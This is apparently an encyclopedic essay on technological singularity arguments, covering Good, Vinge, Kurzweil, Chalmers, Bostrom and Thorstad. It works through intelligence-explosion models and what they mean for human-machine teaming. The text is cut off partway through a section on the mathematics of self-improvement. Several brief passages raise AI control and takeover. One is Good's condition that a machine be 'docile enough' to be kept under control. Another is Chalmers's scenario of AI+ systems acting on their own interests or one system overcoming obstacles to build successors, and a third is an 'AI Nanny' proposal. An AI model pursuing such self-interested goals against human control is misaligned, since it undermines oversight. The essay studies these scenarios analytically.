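# Technological singularity arguments and what they imply for human-machine teaming and human augmentation

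## What people mean by a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes too fast, or becomes too alien, for humans to foresee or steer it. Most writers who use the phrase have artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. They describe machines becoming better than people at designing machines, after which progress runs at the machines' speed. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) use the term more broadly, for an event or phase that would radically change human civilisation and that might result from robotics, genetic engineering or nanotechnology as well as AI. At least three separate claims are called "the singularity", and a person can accept one without accepting the others.

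### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The term "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who created much of game theory and did early work on the theory of computing machines. He died in February 1957. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Ulam describes the conversation in a single undated sentence that does not mention intelligent machines. Because he is paraphrasing, it is unclear which of the two men chose the word. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so erratically that it approaches no value,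 not even infinity.

The idea of a technological singularity is older than the term. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 generalized the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration" for technology. Adams later extended the law to human thought and expected the curve of progress to look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen.

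In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good described how a machine could set off an "intelligence explosion". If it far surpassed every intellectual activity of any human, it would also be better at designing machines, so it could build machines better than itself. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

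Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, combined Good's mechanism with von Neumann's word. He recalled in 2001 that he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and he published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Both passages appear in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. Once people create intelligences greater than their own, Vinge wrote in *Omni*, history reaches a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also complained that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. Vinge (1993) developed the idea at length in *Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He credited von Neumann with the word but thought that von Neumann had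 meant ordinary progress, only faster, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity."

The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the term, mainly through two books, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In the first, he forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity, which he pictures as a fusion of human and machine intelligence, by 2045, and he kept both dates in the second.

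### Three hypotheses under one name

By 2007 people were using the term for such different ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI, complained of "Singularity paste" in an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) published on its blog. He sorted the ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine definitions from the literature, including some that few people would now recognise, such as the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. Sandberg found the same three groups among the definitions and credited Nick Bostrom with noticing them in 1998.

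An **intelligence explosion** would come from a feedback loop. Technology has always come from intelligence, so a technology that raises intelligence can be used to create better technology of the same kind. When AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones, the process is called recursive self-improvement. In the strong version of the claim, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence keeps rising until it reaches physical limits far above human ability. Yudkowsky illustrated the loop with humans who use brain-computer interfaces to become more intelligent, then use their added intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. In that case, the runaway growth would be in human intelligence, and machines would not have left humans behind.

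**Accelerating change** is a claim about trends, and its best-known form is Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001) observed that the best methods of one stage are used to create the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. He added a second feedback, in which people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and the rate of exponential growth itself increases. Any one method eventually runs out of room to improve and levels off in an S-curve. Kurzweil expects another method to take over each time, so that the successive S-curves add up to one smooth rise.

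Kurzweil's main evidence comes from computing. He plotted speed per thousand dollars for 49 machines across the twentieth century and found that the doubling time had shrunk from three years (1910 to 1950) to two (1950 to 1966) to one by the time he wrote. The trend ran through five technologies, from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. He then generalised to technology as a whole, estimating that its rate of progress doubles about every decade. If the rate *t* years after 2000 is 2^(t/10) times the 2000 rate, the twenty-first century adds up to (10/ln 2) × (2^10 − 1), or about 14,800, years of progress at the 2000 rate. Kurzweil's own figure is about 20,000, which is consistent with his claim that the doubling time is itself shrinking.

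Sandberg put Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns into equations. World knowledge *W* sets the speed of technology, *V* = c₁*W*, and knowledge grows at a rate set by that speed, *W*′ = c₂*V*. Knowledge therefore grows exponentially at the rate c₁c₂. Kurzweil then multiplies in computing resources that themselves grow exponentially, which gives double-exponential growth that is extremely fast but finite at every date. Sandberg saw no reason why those resources should grow independently of knowledge. If knowledge also enriches the economy that pays for the computers, the same equations reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil holds instead that growth rates stay finite and that the singularity would look like a break only to people with today's limited minds.

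Outside computing, the evidence for the law is thin. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, collected turning points in the history of the universe, estimated how much complexity each had added, and fitted a giant S-curve with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil re-plotted the same events and concluded that the rate of major shifts doubles every decade. Modis responded by disputing the independence of the data and criticizing Kurzweil's method. The two men drew opposite forecasts from the same events, so the events alone do not seem sufficient to decide between them.

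**The prediction horizon** is a claim about how well we can predict the future once smarter-than-human minds exist. Yudkowsky calls it the Event Horizon, after the boundary around a black hole from which no light escapes, and names Vinge as its advocate. Humans have been the most intelligent creatures on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and every forecast assumes that minds like ours will make the decisions. The strong version holds that predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as intelligent, so the future after such minds arrive would be absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, whose moves could be predicted only by someone able to play at its level.

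The chess example supports a weaker claim than this. A spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still expect it to win, so a person who knows a mind's goals may be able to predict the outcome without predicting the steps. Kurzweil also rejects the strong claim, because he thinks human powers of abstraction are enough for meaningful statements about life after the singularity. Vinge did not hold to it strictly either. He spent much of his essay on the aftermath, which he pictured by analogy with how humans treat animals, and he considered outcomes from extinction to immortality.

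### Why one can hold without the others

The three core claims support each other, as Yudkowsky pointed out, but the strong claims contradict each other. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a forecast for 2099. This forecast contradicts the strong prediction horizon claim because it assumes that humans can predict what smarter minds will do. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim because it assumes that progress will continue at its old pace after faster minds take over the work.

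Even the core claims can be true separately, since change can accelerate without superhuman minds. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg reviews, modelled world output over two million years as three exponential growth modes, for hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. The growth rate rose more than a hundredfold at each change of mode, and neither increase required superhuman intelligence.

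An intelligence explosion does not require earlier acceleration. In what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly from a very low level. Observers barely notice the rise until it crosses the narrow range of human ability. If the machines then take over the design work, an explosion begins from a trend that had looked flat. Sandberg infers that historical growth data probably cannot support or refute either an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Kurzweil's curves, even if accurate, are therefore poor evidence for Good's argument, and a century of steady economic growth is poor evidence against it.

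A prediction horizon can also appear without superhuman minds or accelerating progress. Sandberg describes a model by Hamacher in which supply and demand set the price and quantity of a product in alternating steps. With some settings the series becomes chaotic, and small uncertainties about the starting point grow exponentially, so no one can forecast it beyond a certain point.

Sandberg adds two distinctions that apply to all of these meanings and may matter more to the people affected than the label does. A singularity could be local, the takeoff of one system or small group, or it could change the whole economy. It could also happen on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. A transition on the timescale of history would give people generations to adapt, while one on the timescale of computers might be over before people could meet to discuss it.

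### Vinge's four routes and his dates

Vinge did not assume that the first greater-than-human mind would be a machine. He listed four ways in which one might come about:

1. Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
3. Interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
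4. Biological science improves the natural human intellect.

In the interface and biological routes, the superhuman mind is a person with more closely integrated tools or a better brain. The network route combines people and machines, since the users are part of the superhuman entity. Vinge called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification and thought they were very likely easier than pure AI.

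Vinge also distinguished two grades of superhumanity. Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind that runs much faster. Strong superhumanity is a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. The usual word today is superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field.

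Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which the first three routes depend. He believed that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, by 2023, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. No such intelligence appeared before 2005, as he expected, or by 2023, unless one counts narrow feats like Deep Blue's, which Vinge plainly did not mean. As of October 2026, a little over four years of his window remain.

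Some people in the AI industry say the singularity has already begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and Jack Clark, a co-founder of its rival Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that it had begun that year. Both men lead companies that sell AI, which is a reason for some caution. Altman also described one continuous exponential without a decisive tipping point, which is accelerating change. Vinge predicted an event, the arrival of a mind greater than any human's, which might surprise even the researchers responsible. Altman's remark could be true even if Vinge's prediction fails.

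Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029, which falls inside Vinge's window, and a singularity in 2045, which falls well outside it. The two differ less about when machines will match human intelligence than about how fast change will come after that. Vinge had little doubt that more intelligent machines would follow shortly after human-equivalent ones, while Kurzweil allows sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity.

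### The part left for people

Vinge's human-based routes to superhuman intelligence are forms of human augmentation, which means raising human abilities with drugs, genetic selection or editing, brain implants or closely coupled tools. In human-machine teaming, people and AI systems share a task, and each does part of the work or checks the other. The idea of teaming is much older than Vinge's work. In his 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider foresaw a partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work that prepares the way for decisions. The distinction between augmentation and teaming blurs when a tool is closely coupled to its user. Both are supposed to prevent supersession, in which machines take over the roles where human thought and decision used to matter.

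Whether people keep a role depends on which singularity hypothesis holds and what it assumes about AI. If the singularity is only accelerating change, people can extrapolate the trend, and the question is whether their own abilities, or their partnerships with machines, can keep up with it. Under a strong prediction horizon, nobody can know whether people will have a role, so Kurzweil's hope of a merger is as much a guess as Vinge's fear of extinction. In an intelligence explosion, people keep a role only as long as the self-improvement loop needs human work. Yudkowsky's implant designers would remain part of that loop, but Good's machines would not need people once they designed their own successors.

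## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine, being better than any human at every intellectual activity, would also be better at designing machines. Humans designed the first such machine, so a designer that surpasses humans could produce a better one, and the same reasoning applies to each successor. The result is a series of ever better machines, but the argument doesn't establish how much better each one is, and if the improvements shrink quickly enough, their total stays small.

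Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out this condition when they quote him. An intelligence explosion could happen even if the machine were not docile, but its value to people depends on this condition.

### Chalmers's three premises

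The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, put the argument into numbered premises so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows:

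1. Barring defeaters, people will create human-level AI before long.
2. Once human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, superintelligence will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. Superintelligence will therefore arrive before too long, unless a defeater intervenes.

Chalmers calls these the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. He chose loose time frames to make the premises easier to accept. In 2010 he guessed that human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, though he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Other advocates expect a much faster transition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, predicts one too fast for extended deliberation or slow trial and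 error.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a successful ban on the research would count. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be true by definition. He claims that people and machines will be able to bring about superintelligence, and that they will do so unless some disaster, shortage or decision stops them.

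### Human-level AI

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly by arguing that a brain could be emulated, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. The human brain is a machine in the sense that its parts interact according to laws. If people learn to emulate it, the emulation will behave like a human and will therefore be human-level AI.

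Each step of this argument has opponents. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that no machine can match a human mind. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that any computational machine could emulate human thought, while John Searle and Ned Block held that an emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, as Penrose believes, engineers could build devices that use the same processes. He sets aside Searle's and Block's objection by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. He cannot rule out that the brain is driven by something nonphysical that nobody can copy, but he sees little evidence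 for it.

Twenty-six commentaries on the paper followed. In his 2012 response, *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted about seven wholehearted sceptics among the commentators, only three of whom engaged with his premises in detail. Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar of cultural studies, suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers allowed one century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another for whatever remains of the brain's structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants" estimates.

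The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds before they could design a greater one. Good had also thought that designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. Chalmers answered that people could copy a brain by brute force and study the copy later, or use machine learning or artificial evolution, which need not imitate human thought. The history of AI since then favours Chalmers, because today's leading systems come from machine learning and not from a finished theory of thought.

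Chalmers also argued that because evolution produced human-level intelligence blindly, people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that even if intelligence evolves on almost no planets, the beings who ask how easily it evolves will find themselves on one of the few where it did. Their own existence is then poor evidence that evolving intelligence is easy. The separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses is better evidence, because this selection effect does not undercut it. Chalmers took the objection seriously enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

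Argument alone supports the equivalence premise reasonably well if the premise allows centuries for the work. Someone who rejects it must hold either that the brain is not a mechanism or that people will fail to reproduce what it does within several hundred years. Any particular date needs a different kind of evidence, because the argument constrains the timing very little, as Chalmers's own three-century sketch shows.

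### From human level to AI+

People usually improve on a computational product soon after they invent it. Chalmers expects them to do the same with AI if they create it by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. The extension premise therefore depends entirely on whether such a method will produce human-level AI. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since, as Chalmers notes, getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not more intelligent than the original. Programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution all leave more room for improvement. Emulated brains might also help researchers find one of these methods, especially if the emulations ran on fast hardware or in large groups.

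An opponent could reply that human intelligence is at a peak, or that people can create minds only up to their own level. Chalmers thinks either would be a strange coincidence, because nothing suggests that evolution recently came close to an upper bound. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected in 2012 that a machine in one computational class can never create a machine in a higher class. Chalmers answered that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, which leaves plenty of room above Einstein within it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that the extension premise requires only a small, finite extension.

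The extension premise is modest and seems to be supported by argument, although "soon after" is a guess based on the history of computing. It does not require a wholly artificial system. Drugs, surgery, genetics or implants might raise human brains above today's human range, and Chalmers stipulates that a sufficiently intelligent person whose thinking is partly nonbiological counts as AI+. Someone augmented in this way could then look for further enhancements.

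### The proportionality thesis

To get from AI+ to superintelligence, Chalmers needs successive improvements not to shrink. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system, AI₀ its creator, and δ the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. The proportionality thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this thesis holds, AI₁ can design an AI₂ at least δ times as intelligent as itself, AI₂ can design an AI₃ at least δ times as intelligent as AI₂, and so on by induction.

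A small calculation shows how much depends on the thesis. Suppose superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, and each generation is 10% more intelligent than its creator. Starting at the human level, the series reaches superintelligence in 49 generations, because 1.1^49 is about 107. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the series never gets more than about 21% above its starting point. Both series fit Good's description of machines that design better machines.

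McDermott raised this worry about shrinking gains, and Chalmers replied that his definitions already require each step to be at least δ. This reply is formally correct, but it leaves open whether steps of that size will keep occurring. Chalmers accepted this, called the issues "nontrivial," and suspected that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on them. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had taken up the thesis.

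Chalmers weakened the thesis in ways that help his argument. It only has to hold for some class of systems, provided that people can build a first AI+ of that class and that the gains last for a limited number of generations, which is 49 for a hundredfold rise at 10% each. Chalmers notes that if the thesis is true on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. Repeated 10% gains become equal additions there, and equal additions are shrinking percentages of a growing total. A proponent therefore has to choose a measure on which a hundredfold rise would mean a mind far beyond ours.

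Chalmers also reports a parody he heard from a teacher in a Berkeley audience. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would believe this, because a teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better, and because the capacity of the pupils' brains would eventually limit the gains. Good's argument has the same form, so a defender has to show that designing AI differs from teaching in the respects that make the parody fail. Whether it does depends on facts about machines and research, not on the form of the argument.

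### From design ability to other abilities

Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single thing. Chalmers therefore restates the argument using two specific abilities, G and H, which might be programming ability and some kind of reasoning. G is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more G has a proportionately greater ability to create systems with G. H is an ability that people care about, and a large enough increase in G will always produce any given increase in H. If people can create systems with more G than they have, then, absent defeaters, G will explode and H will rise with it.

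The argument separately assumes that G and H are correlated, which is much more plausible for some abilities than for others. Chalmers finds it more credible for doing science than for being happy, and thinks more calculating power may bring little wisdom. Correlations that hold among humans may also not hold among machines. His partial answer is that G need only correlate with the ability to create systems with H. For example, programming ability might not make a system happy, but it could make the system good at building happy ones.

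His answer widens the range of abilities that could explode. However, nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether a system that becomes much better at writing AI software will also become better at diplomacy, or at building systems that are good at it. Which abilities explode also determines where people can still contribute, since an explosion confined to programming would leave many human skills scarce and valuable.

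### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, described the speed of the process with a formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter on the intelligence explosion, describes optimisation power as the effort applied to making a system smarter, and recalcitrance as how hard it is to make the system smarter through that effort. Bostrom calls the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence a slow takeoff if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days.

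Suppose that a system starts with intelligence 1 and does all the work of improving itself. Each month it supplies optimisation power equal to a tenth of its intelligence. Recalcitrance starts at 1, so the system initially gains 0.1 per month. What happens next depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises:

| Recalcitrance | Intelligence reaches 2 | Intelligence reaches 4 | Intelligence reaches 1,000 |
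|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion to intelligence | 5 months | 7.5 months | 9.99 months |
| Stays at 1 | 6.9 months | 13.9 months | 69 months |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 10 months | 30 months | over 830 years |

With falling recalcitrance, intelligence goes to infinity at ten months (singular growth). Constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, and recalcitrance that rises in proportion to intelligence gives linear growth. The three systems look similar over the first few months.

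Bostrom's own illustration uses falling recalcitrance. He assumes that roughly constant outside effort doubles the system's capacity every 18 months, and that the system then begins to add effort of its own. If the outside researchers keep working at the same rate and the system's effort is proportional to its intelligence, initially matching theirs, then intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow from the assumed recalcitrance, so the case for a fast takeoff needs a reason to believe that assumption.

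### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, challenges the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, and he does not dispute the equivalence premise. The abstract of an earlier version (Thorstad, 2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published abstract calls them "undersupported". The later word fits his argument better, since he aims to put the burden of proof on proponents of the singularity hypothesis and does not claim that an explosion is physically impossible.

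His first objection is about this burden, and it applies to the whole amplification premise. A claim that growth will stay exponential or faster over many orders of magnitude is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. His example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In a well-known model published in 1960, population became infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

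Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he offers this figure to show that exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. But Chalmers allows decades for the step from AI+ to superintelligence, so twenty years is consistent with his claim. Thorstad's objection is therefore much stronger against Bostrom's takeoff in months than against Chalmers's slower version, although Chalmers still needs the doublings to continue.

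Thorstad next argues that **good ideas become harder to find**, which bears on the proportionality thesis. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending yielded over forty US-approved drugs, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Agricultural research spending in developed countries rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry added enough labour and capital to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity.

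Thorstad grants that artificial researchers would manage large stocks of knowledge better than humans do, but he holds that the remaining ideas are hard because of the problem itself, whoever works on it. This seems right, but it does not show that growth must slow. Chipmakers kept up exponential growth despite falling research productivity because their research effort grew fast enough. In an intelligence explosion, increasingly capable AI systems would themselves supply more research effort. Acceleration then depends on whether effort grows faster than ideas become harder to find, which growth models express as the returns to research (*r*). Thorstad's examples establish that ideas become harder to find, but *r* has to be measured to find out whether effort would grow faster.

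Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks mostly casts doubt on the words "soon after". If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the remaining tenth not at all, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Building better hardware requires mines, factories and electricity, and it is hard to believe that all of these would become thousands of times more efficient at once. Thorstad sometimes concludes that one bottleneck would slow an explosion and sometimes that it would halt one, but the arithmetic supports slowing. A process that runs ten times faster could still do a decade of work in a year, so the size of the part that can't be sped up matters more than its existence.

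**Physical limits** restrict how long the proportionality thesis can hold. The best circuits already use transistors only about ten times the width of a typical atom, they use a lot of energy and are hard to cool, and a new semiconductor plant costs billions. In 2010, Chalmers conceded that physical law rules out infinite growth and that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources. But he argued that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limit, and that foreseeable energy supplies should last for many generations of AI+. His point about brains is persuasive as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't show that people or machines can approach the limit quickly.

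### Does faster hardware mean more intelligence?

Thorstad's most specific objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. He relies on a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each area, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly. He also notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which he considers absurd.

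The evidence from games is weaker than it first appears. Strength in chess and Go is usually measured in Elo, a logarithmic scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds against a fixed opponent. Whether performance grew linearly or exponentially depends on whether one measures it by Elo or by odds, which is the problem of scale that Chalmers had pointed out. This defence does not obviously extend to weather forecasts. Thorstad invited his opponents to propose other measures that grow exponentially, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had supplied a plausible one. His challenge is empirical, so newer measurements can meet it.

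Thorstad anticipated two replies based on recent AI research. The first is based on scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size, data and computing power. These are power laws, which he says fall short of the proportionality Chalmers needs. The second is that emergent abilities, which appear suddenly as models grow, might allow a leap to superintelligence. Thorstad thinks someone would have to argue for such a leap, not merely point out that it could happen.

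Chalmers can avoid the objection because he treats intelligence and hardware speed as independent. He makes a separate argument from speed, which he calls a speed explosion. The idea comes from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and from Yudkowsky. Suppose that designers need two years of their own working time to double processor speed. If the designers are AI systems that run on those processors, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months. Ignoring physical limits, speed would become infinite after four years. In 2012 Chalmers argued that speed and sheer numbers might be enough even if algorithms were already near their limits. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

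Sublinear gains in intelligence do not affect this scenario, because the being is faster, not cleverer. However, bottlenecks do affect it. The Manhattan Project also built enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium, which no amount of fast thinking would have finished in a second. The speed explosion works best for research that consists only of thought and computation.

### Turing and Moore's law as evidence

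Chalmers's only direct evidence for the proportionality thesis is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average human. He suggests that the difference between them was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average human could design nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The dispute is about whether gains remain proportional after many rounds of improvement, not whether they once were.

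Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed what he did. Chalmers could speak only of design ability, as his restatement with G allows, but the example would fit no better. Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and his achievements suggest that his own design ability was far above average, not just slightly. Thorstad's criticism seems decisive against the example, but the thesis itself remains open, with very little evidence for or against it.

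Thorstad responds to Bostrom's suggested sources of low recalcitrance one by one. He finds it plausible that people could rapidly improve the first brain emulations, feed an AI the whole Library of Congress or run it on more hardware, but he argues that none of these would keep recalcitrance low for long enough. Bostrom also suggests a single clever software insight and a point at which general reasoning becomes the main source of progress. Thorstad regards both as restatements of the hope that an explosion will happen.

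Participants in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* had reached a similar view of the extra data and hardware. One argued that these are one-off gains that developers will probably have used up on the way to human-level AI. Another suggested that a system might be unable to use such resources until it crosses some threshold, just as a mind that cannot read gets nothing from a library, but conceded that someone would then have to explain the threshold.

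Thorstad's last objection is that Bostrom misreads Moore's law. To justify falling recalcitrance, Bostrom supposes that capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, but the effort needed for each doubling rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising and that Bostrom's own model would not yield even exponential growth.

The correction is right, but the conclusion again depends on the scale. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's formula is the effort needed for one more *unit* of capacity, not for one more doubling. Forty-three years of doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If effort rose eighteen-fold over that period, the effort per added transistor still fell more than 150,000-fold. With transistors as the unit, the correction barely changes Bostrom's picture of falling recalcitrance.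 If each doubling instead adds one equal step of intelligence, the effort per step rose eighteen-fold, and Thorstad is right. His case against Bostrom thus depends almost entirely on whether intelligence grows that much more slowly than hardware. Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that would let anyone measure this.

### Defeaters, and what remains for measurement

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of will. People might decide not to build AI+, or governments might forbid it. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not prevent the research, because a foreign power might then build AI+ first. AI+ systems might also decline to create successors, either because their designers made them reluctant or because they judged that successors would threaten their interests. A single AI+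 that strongly wanted to build successors could overcome these obstacles if it came first. Chalmers thinks other AI+ systems might be able to hold it back if they already existed.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed deliberately creating such a defeater, an "AI Nanny" that would prevent people from building further AI+ until they understood the risks better. Chalmers doubted that this would work without enormous coordination. A nanny is harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready, somebody would probably have built an ordinary system one level higher. Reasoning about intelligence or measuring it cannot settle such questions, because the answers depend on what people and machines choose to do.

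Resource shortages are harder to classify. Chalmers admits that the line between lacking a capacity and being prevented from using it is blurred. If a shortage of chips or energy ended the series early, he could call the shortage a defeater, and his conclusion would remain true. Thorstad is asking whether the growth will actually happen, so he would count the same shortage as refuting the argument.

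Measurement matters most for the proportionality thesis and the correlations between abilities. Researchers can measure whether a better AI system speeds up the making of its successor, and by how much. Gains that shrink from one generation to the next would be strong evidence against an explosion, but proportional gains over a few generations would not show that the gains will stay proportional over the dozens that remain. Researchers could therefore find evidence against the amplification premise fairly early, but they could confirm it only slowly, perhaps not until the explosion was well under way.

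If human-level AI and AI+ arrive but the gains then shrink as in the halving series, machines end up somewhat above the best humans, and human-machine teaming has a lasting place. People might even catch up through ordinary progress. The economist Robin Hanson pointed to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ test scores of about three points per decade, and Chalmers agreed that ninety points over three centuries could bring humans to the level of AI+. If the proportionality thesis holds for dozens of generations, neither this slow rise nor moderate augmentation would keep people level with the machines. Chalmers expects that enhancement that preserves a biological core would be at best the first stage of an explosion, because living brains limit the speed of thought and the ways engineers can rearrange it.

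## The mathematics of self-improvement

Every advance in AI research gives machines more capacity for further research, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas. Thorstad's evidence shows that ideas get harder to find, but not whether a growing supply of artificial researchers would more than offset this. Economists have had an equation for these opposing effects since the 1990s, and several now apply it to AI. In that equation, the answer depends on whether a single exponent is above or below 1.

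Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of AI capability. If *A* doubles, the same capability takes half the computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a simple example. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700, so on that measure *A* rose 700-fold. The simplest model of self-improvement makes the speed of progress depend on the level that *A* has already reached:

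dA/dt = k·A^p

Here dA/dt is how much *A* rises per year, *k* is a constant that scales the rate, and *p* is the key exponent, which economists call an elasticity. If *p* is 1.1, a 1% rise in *A* makes *A* rise 1.1% faster.

- If *p* is below 1, doubling *A* less than doubles the speed of progress, so the percentage growth rate falls as *A* rises. At *p* = ½, for example, *A* eventually grows with the square of time.
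- If *p* equals 1, the percentage growth rate stays constant and *A* grows exponentially, like money at compound interest.
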